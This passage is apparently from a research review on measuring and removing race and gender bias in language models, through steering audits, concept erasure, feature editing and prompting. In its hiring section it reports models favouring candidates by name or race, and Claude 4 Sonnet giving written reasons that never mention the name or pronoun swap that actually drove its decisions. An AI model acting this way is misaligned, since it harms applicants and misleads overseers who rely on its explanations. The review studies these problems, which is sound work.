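|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | 3.21 | 2.69 |
| Ministral 8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | 6.61 | 6.39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
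| Saul-7B | 2.91 | −14.70 | 19.66 | 4.62 |

The identity vector comes from texts by people who wrote both as themselves and as someone of another race. Cyberey and colleagues emphasise that the two steering scores always agree on the direction of the bias in this task, whereas the two kinds of prompt sometimes disagree. For most models, the two vectors also give scores of similar size. But for Saul-7B, a model trained on legal documents, changing the vector lowers the score from 19.66 to 4.62. Cyberey and colleagues suggest that this is because the vectors come from different layers and have different scales. If the audit used a threshold of five points, Saul-7B would fail with one vector and pass with the other.

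Agreement between two vectors is also weaker evidence than it seems, because vectors that point in nearly the same direction will usually give similar slopes, whether or not that direction represents race well. For the three general-purpose models, the cosine between the two race vectors is 0.68 to 0.84, which is very high for a space with thousands of dimensions.

The column for stated race is the most awkward for the method. All four models convict less often, by 6 to 15 points, when the prompt says that the defendant is Black, but they convict more often when their activations are steered towards "Black". Post-training may have taught the models to be careful when a prompt mentions race, while leaving the association with dialect in place. Alternatively, the vector may capture only part of what the models represent about race. Hu and colleagues found that models represent explicit racial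 labels separately from associated features such as language and geography. In either case, "sensitivity to race" is too broad a name for what the slope measures here.

Steering can also be less sensitive than stating race in the prompt. When prompts for the admissions task stated race, Qwen2.5 favoured Black applicants by 3.18 points, but steering gave only 0.88 with one vector and 0.14 with the other. Ministral favoured Black applicants by 1.98 points when race was stated, but steering gave −1.31 and −1.05. An auditor who used only steering would have missed most of the effect in Qwen2.5 and reported the effect in Ministral in the opposite direction.

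### Testing the extra bias with names

The large steering score for Llama 3.1 on credit could mean that the prompts missed a real bias or that steering created one. To find out which, Cyberey and colleagues removed the gender field from the 1,000 profiles and added first names. They used US birth records to calculate the share of babies with each name who were girls, sorted the names into 11 groups by this share, and gave every profile one name from each group.

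First they checked whether the gender vector was related to the gender associated with each name. They had each model complete "The gender of [name] is" and measured the activation's projection on the vector. The projections correlated at 0.70 to 0.82 with the share of girls among those given each name. All four models also became less likely to give a bad rating as the names became more feminine, the same direction of bias they had found with steering.

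The next table compares the scores. The extreme-names column uses only names at the very ends of the scale, and the column after it adds names that were at least 90% male or female.

| Model | Gender stated | Extreme names | Names at least 90% one gender | Steering, first vector | Steering, second vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −1.26 | −5.11 | −4.82 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −1.02 | −2.36 | −0.93 |
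| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.03 | −1.17 | −1.78 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | 1.10 | −1.84 | −0.44 | −3.66 | −2.15 |

(For Qwen2.5, Cyberey and colleagues swap the values for stated gender and the second vector elsewhere in the paper.)

The best evidence for steering is the result for Fin-Llama3, a model trained on financial text. Stating the applicant's gender suggested a small bias against women, but steering with either vector suggested a bias against men, as did every set of names. An auditor who relied on the gender field alone would have gotten the direction of the bias wrong.

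The evidence for the size of the bias is much weaker. Cyberey and colleagues argue that the scores from names approach the steering estimate as the names become more strongly gendered. But for Llama 3.1, only the extreme names come close. Adding names that are at least 90% male or female shrinks the score from −4.26 to −1.26, though most people would consider those names clearly gendered too. For Qwen2.5, the extreme names give a slightly smaller score than the wider set.

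The extreme names may also be unusual in other ways. If the filter kept only names recorded for a single sex, it would have excluded very common names such as Mary and James, which are recorded for at least a few babies of the other sex. The remaining names would be rarer and could suggest a different ethnicity or age. Some of the jump from −1.26 to −4.26 may therefore be unrelated to gender.

The two kinds of score don't use the same scale, either. A score from names is the whole difference between the female and male groups, while the steering score is the change per unit of λ, which spans two units, from −1 to 1. A slope of −5.11 therefore implies a difference of about 10 points between the most masculine and most feminine settings, more than twice what even the extreme names produced. How close the two methods' results seem depends partly on this choice of unit.

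### Activations that no prompt would produce

Another possibility is that steering moves the model into states it would never reach on its own. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that activations normally stay within a limited region, and that later layers process them less reliably the further steering pushes them out of it. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) distinguishes steering in a straight line from steering along the curved surface where the model's natural activations lie. Cyberey and colleagues steer in a straight line and acknowledge that some features need more than one dimension.

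The method's choice of scale makes this problem more likely. In the earlier example with k = 5, setting λ to −1 puts an activation at −5 on the gender direction, although only a tenth of the male-leaning texts lay beyond −3. The method also moves every token in the prompt to the same position on the gender direction. In an ordinary profile, a word like "female" might carry a strong gender signal, but the loan amount and the punctuation probably wouldn't. The slope also gives the most weight to the largest coefficients, where the activations are likely to be least natural.

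An auditor could reduce the risk by measuring the slope only over the range of projections that real profiles produce. Repeating the test with random vectors of the same length would also help, since Cyberey and colleagues compare each vector only with a second vector for the same concept.

### Checking unrelated variables

A gender vector might also change how the model uses information that should affect the decision. Cyberey and colleagues test for this with the first-order Sobol' index, the share of the variation in the model's output that one variable explains on its own. Suppose the average "bad credit" probability is 0.5 for the half of applicants with a history of late payments and 0.3 for the other half. The variance of these two averages is 0.01. If the probability's variance across all applicants is 0.03, the index for payment history is 0.01 / 0.03 = 0.33.

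They computed the index for the most important variables in the credit task, such as credit history and length of employment, with and without each kind of change. Steering changed the index by at most 0.01 for any variable, while stating gender in the prompt changed it by up to 0.02 and adding names by up to 0.07. This is good evidence that steering doesn't disrupt the model's use of the rest of the profile, at least towards the feminine end, since they averaged the index only over λ from 0 to 1.

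But the check can't show that the vector contains only gender. Suppose the vector also included a signal for "cautious with money", and steering therefore lowered every applicant's risk by five points. Credit history would still explain the same share of the variation, so the index wouldn't change. This could happen because the texts used to build the gender vector deliberately include stereotyped traits. Cyberey and colleagues want the vector to capture such associations, since a model may discriminate through them. But a bank would still need to know whether its model favours caution or favours women.

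### Measuring bias from concept vectors alone

*Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (Gao, Wan and colleagues, 2025) proposes BiasLens, which compares a target concept, such as "doctor", with two reference concepts, such as "male" and "female", rather than testing decisions. For each concept, it trains a linear classifier at every layer to separate sentences about the concept from random web text, and uses the classifier's direction as a steering vector. It then steers the model through all of its layers until each classifier detects the concept with at least 99.9% confidence.

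A sparse autoencoder (SAE) converts the final activations from before and after steering into lists of features. BiasLens scales each list to a standard length and subtracts one from the other to get a vector for the concept. The bias score is the difference between two cosines:

bias = | cos(**doctor**, **male**) − cos(**doctor**, **female**) |

If the cosines were 0.50 and 0.42, the score would be 0.08. The vertical bars discard the sign, so the score alone doesn't show which gender the model associates with doctors.

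The method is fast, and an auditor can try many concepts without writing test questions. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, "surgery" scored 0.113 for public against private insurance and 0.030 for white against Black. A list of such scores could help an auditor decide what to test next. But the auditor would need evidence that the scores predict what the model does before using them as measurements of bias.

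Gao and colleagues report strong agreement with existing measures of behaviour, but the evidence is limited. They compared rankings of six target concepts, such as "food" and "service", using the sentiment of Yelp and IMDB reviews. With six items, swapping two neighbours in a ranking lowers the correlation from 1.00 to 0.94, so a few small differences can change the result a lot. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlations with four measures of behaviour were 1.00, 0.71, −0.71 and −0.94. The last value means that BiasLens ranked the concepts in almost the opposite order. None of these comparisons involved decisions about people.

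### Whether internal bias predicts biased decisions

Researchers often call a measure of a model's associations "intrinsic" and a measure of its performance on a task "extrinsic". In an early and influential test of the link between them, *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) trained hundreds of models on word embeddings that they had made more or less biased. They measured bias in the embeddings with the association test from Caliskan and colleagues, then measured bias in the models on two tasks, working out which person a pronoun refers to and detecting hate speech. A few combinations showed a moderately high correlation, but most showed none or a negative one.

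This result concerns fixed word vectors, not the activations of modern language models, and it arose partly because the two measures covered different biases. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis using words from the application tests, so that both measures covered the same bias. The correlations became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed close to zero for hate speech. Even when the association test found no bias, the difference in performance on pronouns was about 0.1.

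*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found a similar dependence on data in language models. One intrinsic measure correlated strongly with bias on a task when both used the same dataset, but explained only 2.5% of the variation in that bias when it used a different dataset. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) criticises earlier studies for using different metrics to measure bias in the pretrained model and bias on the task. Using the same metric for both, it finds that biases in a pretrained model can carry over to tasks given through prompts.

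Tests closer to real use have been less encouraging. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) compared three standard tests of gender and occupation bias with the bias in bedtime stories, user personas and English exercises written by seven models. The model that scored best on the standard tests was the least biased in these texts no more often than expected by chance.

Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested eight more recent models with Chilean surnames that suggest high or ordinary social status. When the models guessed a person's background from the surname alone, seven of the eight clearly linked the elite surnames with higher status. The largest gap was 62 percentage points, in Gemini 3.6 Flash. But when the same surnames appeared on otherwise identical applications for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid, five models treated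 them almost equally, and the other three showed no consistent preference for the elite names. The correlation between the strength of a model's association and its bias in decisions was only 0.20.

That correlation is very uncertain because it comes from only eight models, and their decisions showed little bias for any measure to predict. Abdullah X also measured associations through prompts rather than activations. The result does show that a model can have a strong association without using it in a decision, and a purely internal audit can't rule this out.

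Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, found a connection between GPT-4's word associations and its decisions. They asked it to assign words such as "wedding" and "office" to names such as Julia and Ben, and then to make a related decision, such as who should lead a management workshop. The odds of a biased decision were about 2.7 times as high when the word task showed complete stereotyping as when it showed none. This prompt-based measure predicted decisions better than embeddings did, but the comparison was a poor test of internal measures because the embeddings came from a separate OpenAI model. GPT-4 also did both tasks in one conversation, so its word choices may have influenced its decisions.

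In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) tested the causal effect of reducing internal bias by retraining three models to give stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers similar probabilities. They then trained the models to predict income, employment and credit risk. Fairness improved in 23 of 27 comparisons with models that hadn't been retrained first, although many of the improvements were small. On credit risk, however, the gap between men and women in Llama 3.1's rate of positive predictions grew from 5.0 to 11.8 percentage points, so reducing an internal bias can improve fairness on average and still make a particular decision less fair.

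The steering audit avoids part of this problem because it measures the decision itself. Like BiasLens, it starts from an internal direction, but the slope would be zero if the model never used that direction in its decision. It is still uncertain whether the model uses the direction in the same way when ordinary prompts, rather than an auditor, set the model's position along it.

### What auditors can look at

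Steering requires more access than most outside auditors have. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes white-box access, which includes fine-tuning, from grey-box access to limited internal information such as output probabilities. It also describes "outside-the-box" access to training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. As far as was publicly known in January 2024, outside audits of leading private models had relied mainly on black-box access.

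They argue that a black-box audit can find only the problems its inputs trigger, and that a developer who knows the tests can train a model to pass them. With white-box access, an auditor can also look for evidence that a problem is absent. If no classifier could predict from a model's activations whether a user was liberal or conservative, the model would be unlikely to tailor its answers to the user's politics. The argument is sound in principle, but an auditor can miss a signal that is there. In the mortgage study described earlier, SAEs found no feature for race, although demographic information was affecting the model's decisions.

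*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box audits are the minimum auditors need. These audits reflect how a system behaves in practice, and they work for any kind of model. In the credit experiment, steering pointed to a bias in Fin-Llama3 that the obvious prompts had not revealed, but only ordinary prompts containing names showed that the bias could affect an applicant. Using internal tests to find suspicious cases and black-box tests to confirm them seems better than relying on either alone.

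Developers worry that white-box audits could leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest several protections, including supervised work at the developer's offices, confidentiality agreements like those in financial auditing, and software that runs an auditor's tests without letting the auditor copy the weights. The last option would suit a steering audit well, because the auditor would only need to send in texts, have the software compute a vector and add it at one layer, and receive the resulting probabilities. The software would still have to limit what it returned, because some internal values could help someone reconstruct the model.

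A legal duty to audit doesn't necessarily give auditors this access. In early 2024, Casper and colleagues cited New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and the draft EU AI Act, which provided for external oversight of high-risk systems. They also noted that calls for audits often don't specify the form of access. An auditor can compare how often a hiring tool selects men and women without seeing the model's activations, so a rule that requires only this comparison gives the developer no reason to share them.

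Voluntary reporting hasn't filled this gap for decision models. Havinga found no internal or external bias measurements in the model cards and announcements checked for the 2026 study. The card for Kev, an open model, warns against using it for consequential decisions about people without human review and states that its biases "are not measured". Anyone can download Kev's weights and try a steering audit. Jev, the closed model in the study, runs through its maker's online service, so an outsider with ordinary access can change the gender in a prompt but can't steer the model's activations.

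## Editing representations to reduce bias

The simplest way to remove a concept from an activation is to subtract the activation's projection on the concept's direction. For example, the activation (3, 1, 2) has a projection of 2.6 on the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). Subtracting 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) leaves (1.44, −1.08, 2), whose projection is 1.44 × 0.6 − 1.08 × 0.8 = 0. If this direction represented gender, the word's edited activation would no longer lean male or female along it.

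In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the gender component from every word in their embedding that ought to be neutral. They also adjusted pairs of gendered words so that each neutral word was equally close to both words in a pair. Removing the gender component eliminated direct bias by their own measure, which is based on the size of each neutral word's projection onto the gender direction.

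### What subtraction leaves behind

Gonen and Goldberg (2019) argued in *Lipstick on a Pig* that this edit mostly hides the bias. They took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words in the original embedding, leaving out words like "mother" that are gendered by definition. They then clustered the edited vectors into two groups without using gender labels, and the groups matched the words' original leanings 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the edit. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 of the most biased words predicted the original leaning of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3%.

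Removing two words' projections onto the gender direction changes their dot product only by the product of those projections. Occupations had an average projection of 0.08 in Bolukbasi and colleagues' embedding, so the change for a typical pair is about 0.006, while identical words have a dot product of 1. "Nurse" therefore stays about as close to "receptionist" and "caregiver" as before, and its neighbours still reflect the stereotype. Among professions, the correlation between a word's original bias and the share of male-leaning words near it fell only from 0.747 to 0.606.

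Some of this grouping probably reflects topic rather than gender itself. The most male-leaning words included "rookie" and "journeyman", and the most female-leaning included "petite" and "breastfeeding", so an algorithm could reproduce much of the grouping by separating words about sport from words about clothes and babies. This is still a problem for an auditor, because a program that ranks résumés can favour men by favouring words about sport, whether or not it has a gender direction.

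### Removing one direction after another

The difference between "he" and "she" may also be only one of many directions that carry gender. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) used classifiers to find the others, in a procedure called iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors.
2. Subtract each vector's projection on the classifier's direction. What remains lies in the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors it can't tell apart.
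3. Train a new classifier on the edited vectors and repeat, until no classifier does better than always guessing the larger group.

After 35 rounds of finding and removing directions from a set of word embeddings, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-leaning from female-leaning words fell from 100% to 49.3%. Removing ten directions found this way lowered it to 54.4%, while removing ten directions based on hand-picked pairs such as "woman" and "man" left it at 80.7%.

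Ravfogel and colleagues then reran Gonen and Goldberg's tests. The clusters no longer matched gender at all, and male and female names no longer differed significantly in their association with career and family words. The type of nonlinear classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used fell to chance, but a small neural network still recovered gender with 85% accuracy. The neighbours had hardly changed either, with a correlation of 0.734 for professions, compared with 0.852 before. INLP therefore answers the objection about clusters but not the one about neighbours. (Ravfogel and colleagues point out that "chemist" may count as male-leaning here only because it is close to other sciences.)

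Each round also deletes a dimension, which can remove useful information. Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 classifiers to remove gender from BERT's activations for short biographies. Accuracy at predicting a person's profession fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. The gap between men and women in how often the prediction was right, averaged over professions, fell from 0.184 to 0.095.

Hiding gender from linear classifiers may not require many rounds of projection. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection, along the difference between the two groups' averages, did this about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. INLP did better on the name association tests, but most of its effects came after linear classifiers could no longer detect gender. The paper therefore argues that INLP may not remove subtler forms of bias.

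### What LEACE guarantees

*LEACE* by Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) includes a proof that explains why one projection can be enough. A linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average activation, so if men and women have the same average activation, they also have the same average score. The paper proves that no linear classifier can then predict gender with a lower loss than one that gives everybody the same score. This holds for any convex loss, including the usual training losses. The paper also proves the converse, that if the averages differ, some linear classifier can do better.

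Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. Suppose activations have two uncorrelated numbers, with variances of 4 and 1, and the averages for men and women differ by (2, 1). One person's activation lies (3, 1) from the overall average. Subtracting its projection on the difference removes 1.4 × (2, 1) and leaves (0.2, −0.4). LEACE also subtracts a multiple of (2, 1), but it divides by the variances when working out how much:

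(2 × 3/4 + 1 × 1/1) / (2²/4 + 1²/1) = 2.5 / 2 = 1.25

This leaves (0.5, −0.25). Both edits equalise the averages, but the mean squared change over all activations is 2.5 with LEACE and 3.4 with plain subtraction.

The guarantee holds exactly only for the data used to fit the edit, and it doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers. Suppose half the men have a value of −1, the other half have 1, and all the women have 0. The averages are equal, so ordinary training would produce a linear classifier that gives everyone the same score, but a rule that checks whether the value is 0 would identify everyone's gender correctly. The guarantee also concerns only the loss that training minimises, so a linear classifier can still be more accurate than chance. In this example, a single cutoff at 0.5 would be right for 75% of people if the groups were the same size.

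Keeping edits small matters most when researchers edit every layer. Belrose and colleagues did this to remove information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from language models. LEACE raised LLaMA 7B's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while an older method with the same guarantee raised it to 3.24. Removing random directions had no effect. Careful edits avoid unnecessary damage, but removing a concept that a model relies on will still make its predictions worse.

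### How bias returns through the task

On biographies, LEACE reduced the gap between men and women from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy at predicting professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when Belrose and colleagues refitted the profession classifier to the edited activations, accuracy recovered to 78.1% and the gap widened to 0.158. Refitting reversed around two-thirds of the improvement, even though linear classifiers still could not detect gender in the activations.

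A proof by He, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* suggests why. Suppose everyone in a dataset is a nurse or a professor, and 80% of the women but only 20% of the men are nurses. If male and female nurses had the same average activation, **n**, and male and female professors had the same average, **p**, the overall averages would be:

- women: 0.8**n** + 0.2**p**
- men: 0.2**n** + 0.8**p**

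These are equal only if **n** = **p**, in which case no linear classifier could predict the profession. An edit that hides gender across the whole dataset and keeps some linear signal for profession must therefore leave men and women distinguishable within at least one profession. Fairness gaps like the one in the biographies test compare men and women within the same profession, where this edit gives no protection.

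Their alternative equalises the averages within each profession. Gender can still be predicted overall, because knowing that someone is a nurse is evidence about their gender. This is probably better for a hiring tool, since the aim is to treat equally qualified people alike rather than to hide their gender. He, Li and their co-authors tested the method on photographs and chest X-rays, not on language models. Ravfogel and colleagues had noticed the same problem in 2020, and for the biographies they trained each INLP classifier on people from a single profession.

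### Setting the projection to a neutral value

Subtracting an activation's whole projection onto the direction sets that projection to zero, but zero needn't be neutral. Affine editing sets the projection to a chosen value instead, usually the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If the average projection were 1 for men and 3 for women, the target would be 2. The activation (3, 1, 2) has a projection of 2.6 onto the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), so the edit would subtract 0.6 times the direction, giving (2.64, 0.52, 2). The steering audit by Cyberey and colleagues begins with a similar step.

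In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) applied affine editing to models making hiring decisions. For each layer, they took the difference between the average activations for White and Black people, and between those for men and women, using decision scenarios written by a language model. They divided each number in these differences by its standard deviation and scaled the results to length 1 to get a race direction and a gender direction. The edit then moved every token's activation at every layer to the midpoint between the two groups' averages along each direction.

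They had first tried plain subtraction. It worked for Gemma 2 27B and Mistral Small 24B, but left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. This may be because Gemma 3's activations are unusually large, so zero is far from the values the model normally computes.

Because the edit divides by the standard deviations, it also doesn't generally make the two groups' averages equal. In the LEACE example, the averages would still differ by (0.5, −0.5), so a linear classifier could still detect gender. If the edit makes hiring decisions fairer, then decisions can improve without erasing gender completely.

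### Hiring with realistic prompts

Earlier researchers had found that a simple instruction not to discriminate could remove racial and gender bias from models' hiring decisions. Karvonen and Marks suspected that this worked only because the tests contained so little detail. They gave models real résumés from the information technology sector, changed the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or White man or woman, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, one of which explicitly forbade both discriminating against historically disadvantaged groups and favouring them.

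With these bare prompts, the four open models showed racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points in interview rates. Karvonen and Marks then added an employer's name, job locations and text from the company's careers page. With Meta as the employer, Mistral Small's gap rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Removing all the diversity language from Meta's page made little difference, so the models weren't simply following the company's stated values.

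Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the bias, but it returned when they were instructed to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The written reasoning didn't reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the name and pronouns changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. In one case, it accepted "Tamika Williams" and rejected "Todd Baker" with the same résumé. Both explanations mentioned the résumé's format and lack of modern technology, but the model treated these as reasons for rejection only in Baker's case.

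The edit reduced the gaps in the four open models to under 1 point in most tests and under 2.5 points in every test. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni group from Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or from Georgetown or Emory. The directions came from artificial scenarios with explicit clues to race but still worked on real résumés with indirect ones, so they transferred better than Nguyen and Tan's race subspaces.

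The table shows the cost, using MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the average interview rate with realistic prompts.

| Model | MMLU before (%) | MMLU after (%) | Interview rate before (%) | Interview rate after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9 | 79.8 | 39.7 | 32.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7 | 75.2 | 79.6 | 79.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3 | 76.2 | 83.1 | 86.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2 | 69.5 | 53.5 | 67.0 |

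Correcting bias can't fully explain the 13.5-point rise in Gemma 3 12B's average interview rate, though Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to it. The largest gap they report between groups, for any combination of model, context and instruction, is 15 points. With two groups of equal size, closing that gap by raising the lower rate would raise the average by only 7.5 points. The edit seems to have raised this model's interview rates for all groups. With the bare prompts, where there was little bias to correct, no model's rate changed by more than 1.8 points.

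This is still the strongest evidence that editing a direction can make decisions fairer. A test with random directions would strengthen it, since deleting a random subspace accounted for much of Nguyen and Tan's best-known result. The experiments also covered only two races and two genders, and the prompts had no detailed job descriptions.

Karvonen and Marks also explored whether a model's internals could be used to predict bias before it appeared in decisions. Models seemed to become more biased with realistic prompts when more of the features that most affected their answers were related to race or gender. But the researchers had few models and many ways to run the analysis, and their attempts to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail gave inconsistent results.

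### Removing features by hand

A researcher who doesn't know which concept to remove can look for it among the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). *Sparse Feature Circuits*, by Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), introduced a method for this called SHIFT. They trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. All the professors in the training biographies were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could tell them apart by gender alone.

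They then estimated which SAE features the classifier relied on and found 67. After reading examples of text that activated each one, they judged 55 to be irrelevant to the profession and set them to zero. Some of these features, for example, promote female-associated words in women's biographies. They tested the edited classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, a gender accuracy of 50% means that the classifier's answers predict gender no better than chance, and "worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

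| Classifier | Profession (%) | Gender (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| After removal and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

This repair is impressive because it used no biographies of male nurses or female professors. Retraining the classifier on the original, one-sided biographies even improved it, whereas refitting after LEACE brought back much of the bias. However, the case was easy because it involved only two professions and a tiny model, and anyone reading features from such a dataset would be looking for gender.

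Reading features one at a time is also slow. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes an automated version of SHIFT, which picks the features that contribute most to a gender classifier. This saves labour but loses SHIFT's main advantage, because someone now has to name the unwanted concept and label examples of it.

### Keeping the knowledge and losing the stereotype

An edit should ideally remove a model's stereotypes but keep knowledge it needs to translate well, such as that "Maria" is usually a woman's name. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) tested whether this is possible. They had Gemma 2 9B assign a race or gender to 400 names, where there is a right answer, and to 41 professions, where any preference is a stereotype. The model also assigned education levels to the professions, which is partly a matter of fact.

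For each task, they chose 100 SAE features per layer and set them to zero. With one method, attribution, they picked the features with the largest estimated effect on the model's answer. With another, they picked those whose activity correlated most with a demographic label. They measured bias as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's answers from an even split between groups or, for education, from US labour statistics. Measured against an even split between men and women, the divergence is 0 if the answers are evenly split, about 0.37 if they split 90 to 10, and 0.69 if they are all the same.

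Shan and Mueller used attribution to find the features for race and names. Removing those features cut racial bias about professions by 34.2% and lowered accuracy on names by 2.1%. The equivalent edit for gender cut bias by 6.1% and raised accuracy on names by 0.8%. They conclude that stereotypes and legitimate knowledge rely on independent mechanisms.

For gender, there is little evidence that bias is independent of the model's ability to recognise demographics. The bias barely changed for nearly all of the professions, so the edit may have preserved the model's knowledge only because it had so little effect. For race, the effect was larger but uneven. Answers became more balanced for engineers and developers but less balanced for janitors and carpenters. Removing features that both methods had picked sometimes raised racial bias by more than 95%. Shan and Mueller themselves describe racial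 bias as deeply entangled with the model's ability to recognise race, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the two are independent.

An edit that looks sensible can increase bias. For education, removing the features with the largest effect on the answer raised bias by 75.5%, because the model began to answer "Bachelor's" for almost everything. Removing the correlated features instead reduced bias by 30.7%. Many of the most influential features responded to formal or technical language and had no obvious link to any group, so an auditor who searched only for features labelled "race" or "gender" would probably have missed them.

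### Side effects

In *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), Anthropic strengthened and weakened 29 SAE features in Claude 3 Sonnet and measured the effects on general knowledge and on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias. Steering between −5 and 5 on Anthropic's scale did little harm to the model's general knowledge, but steering beyond that range quickly degraded it.

Turning up a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" across this whole range raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%, although the feature doesn't necessarily respond to text about age. A feature for opposition to abortion changed answers about immigration by 21.6%, while the feature for immigration changed them by only 3.9%. Anthropic concluded that a feature's label doesn't reliably indicate how the feature affects the model's answers.

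The two most promising features were one for neutrality and one for considering multiple perspectives. Turning up either one reduced bias scores in all nine of BBQ's categories, and the multiple-perspectives feature did so without lowering accuracy. However, a neutrality feature may simply make the model answer "unknown" more often. In a limited comparison on political questions, ordinary prompts were about as precise as features.

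Post-training may worsen the side effects of steering. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports that steering against social bias suppressed stereotypes in pretrained models but mostly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned ones, a failure that was not visible in overall scores. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) attributes such side effects to different behaviours sharing the same subspaces. If that is right, choosing a better direction will only partly solve the problem.

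### Editing the weights

An edit to activations works only while the software running the model applies it, so anyone who copies the model can leave it out. Changing the weights avoids this problem. In *BiasEdit*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to edit the weights in a few of a model's layers. The training objective was to make the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped versions of a StereoSet sentence equally probable without changing the probability of the meaningless version.

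The table compares their method with INLP and SentenceDebias, which both edit activations in Llama 3 8B. SentenceDebias does this by subtracting the projection on a bias subspace. The figures are StereoSet stereotype scores, where 50 is ideal, and the brackets give the change in the language modelling score.

| Method | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3 | 65.0 | 60.9 |
| INLP | 68.2 (−1.4) | 65.2 (−0.1) | 62.2 (0.0) |
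| SentenceDebias | 68.6 (−0.2) | 65.0 (−1.1) | 59.9 (−0.7) |
| BiasEdit | 49.2 (−13.4) | 53.5 (−11.8) | 51.1 (−10.0) |

The activation edits had almost no effect here, so they did almost no harm. BiasEdit came close to the ideal score, but on the gender examples Llama preferred the meaningless sentence in 18% of comparisons after the edit, up from about 4%. Accuracy on BoolQ, a reading test, fell from 70.0% to 65.2%, although two other tests changed less. Xu and colleagues describe the effect on general ability as little to none, which seems to understate it.

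BiasEdit also had an advantage in this comparison because its training objective is nearly the same as the test. The editing networks apparently received the test sentences and produced a new edit for each batch. The scores therefore show that the method can repair stereotypes it is given, but they are weaker evidence that it can repair stereotypes nobody has listed. Gonen and Goldberg's objection applies here too, since an edit can satisfy one definition of bias and leave the rest in place.

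### Prompts as the rival

*BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025), the broadest recent comparison of methods, tested four kinds of prompt and four kinds of training on up to seven models. On BBQ questions that can't be answered from the information given, an answer counted as bias-free if it was either "unknown" or the opposite of the stereotype. The average share of bias-free answers was between 68% and 92% for the four prompts, depending on the model, compared with 44% to 76% for training. Asking the model to think step by step about avoiding bias often worked best.

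One of the training methods edits a model's weights using a direction, which it finds by training a copy of the model to be biased and computing how the copy's weights differ from the original's. It then subtracts that difference from the original's weights. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the bias-free score from 52% to 83%, but accuracy on COPA, a test of common sense, fell from 94% to 60%.

The prompt offers two people to choose between, so a model that picked one at random would score 50%. Six of the seven unmodified models scored between 44% and 54%. Much of the improvement in these scores may therefore come from models learning to answer "unknown", which is correct for these questions but which a model can learn without losing a stereotype. A model too damaged to choose could also score well.

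This probably explains much of the apparent conflict with Karvonen and Marks, who found prompts unreliable. A hiring prompt requires a yes or no on each candidate, so the model has no way to decline, and the bias is visible only when someone compares decisions. Prompts may also fail to remove bias from code. *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found bias scores of 28% to 61% in programs written by language models and concluded that simple changes to the prompt can't neutralise it. *BiasFreeBench* includes no edits to activations, so it can't show whether a good prompt works better than a good edit on the same decision.

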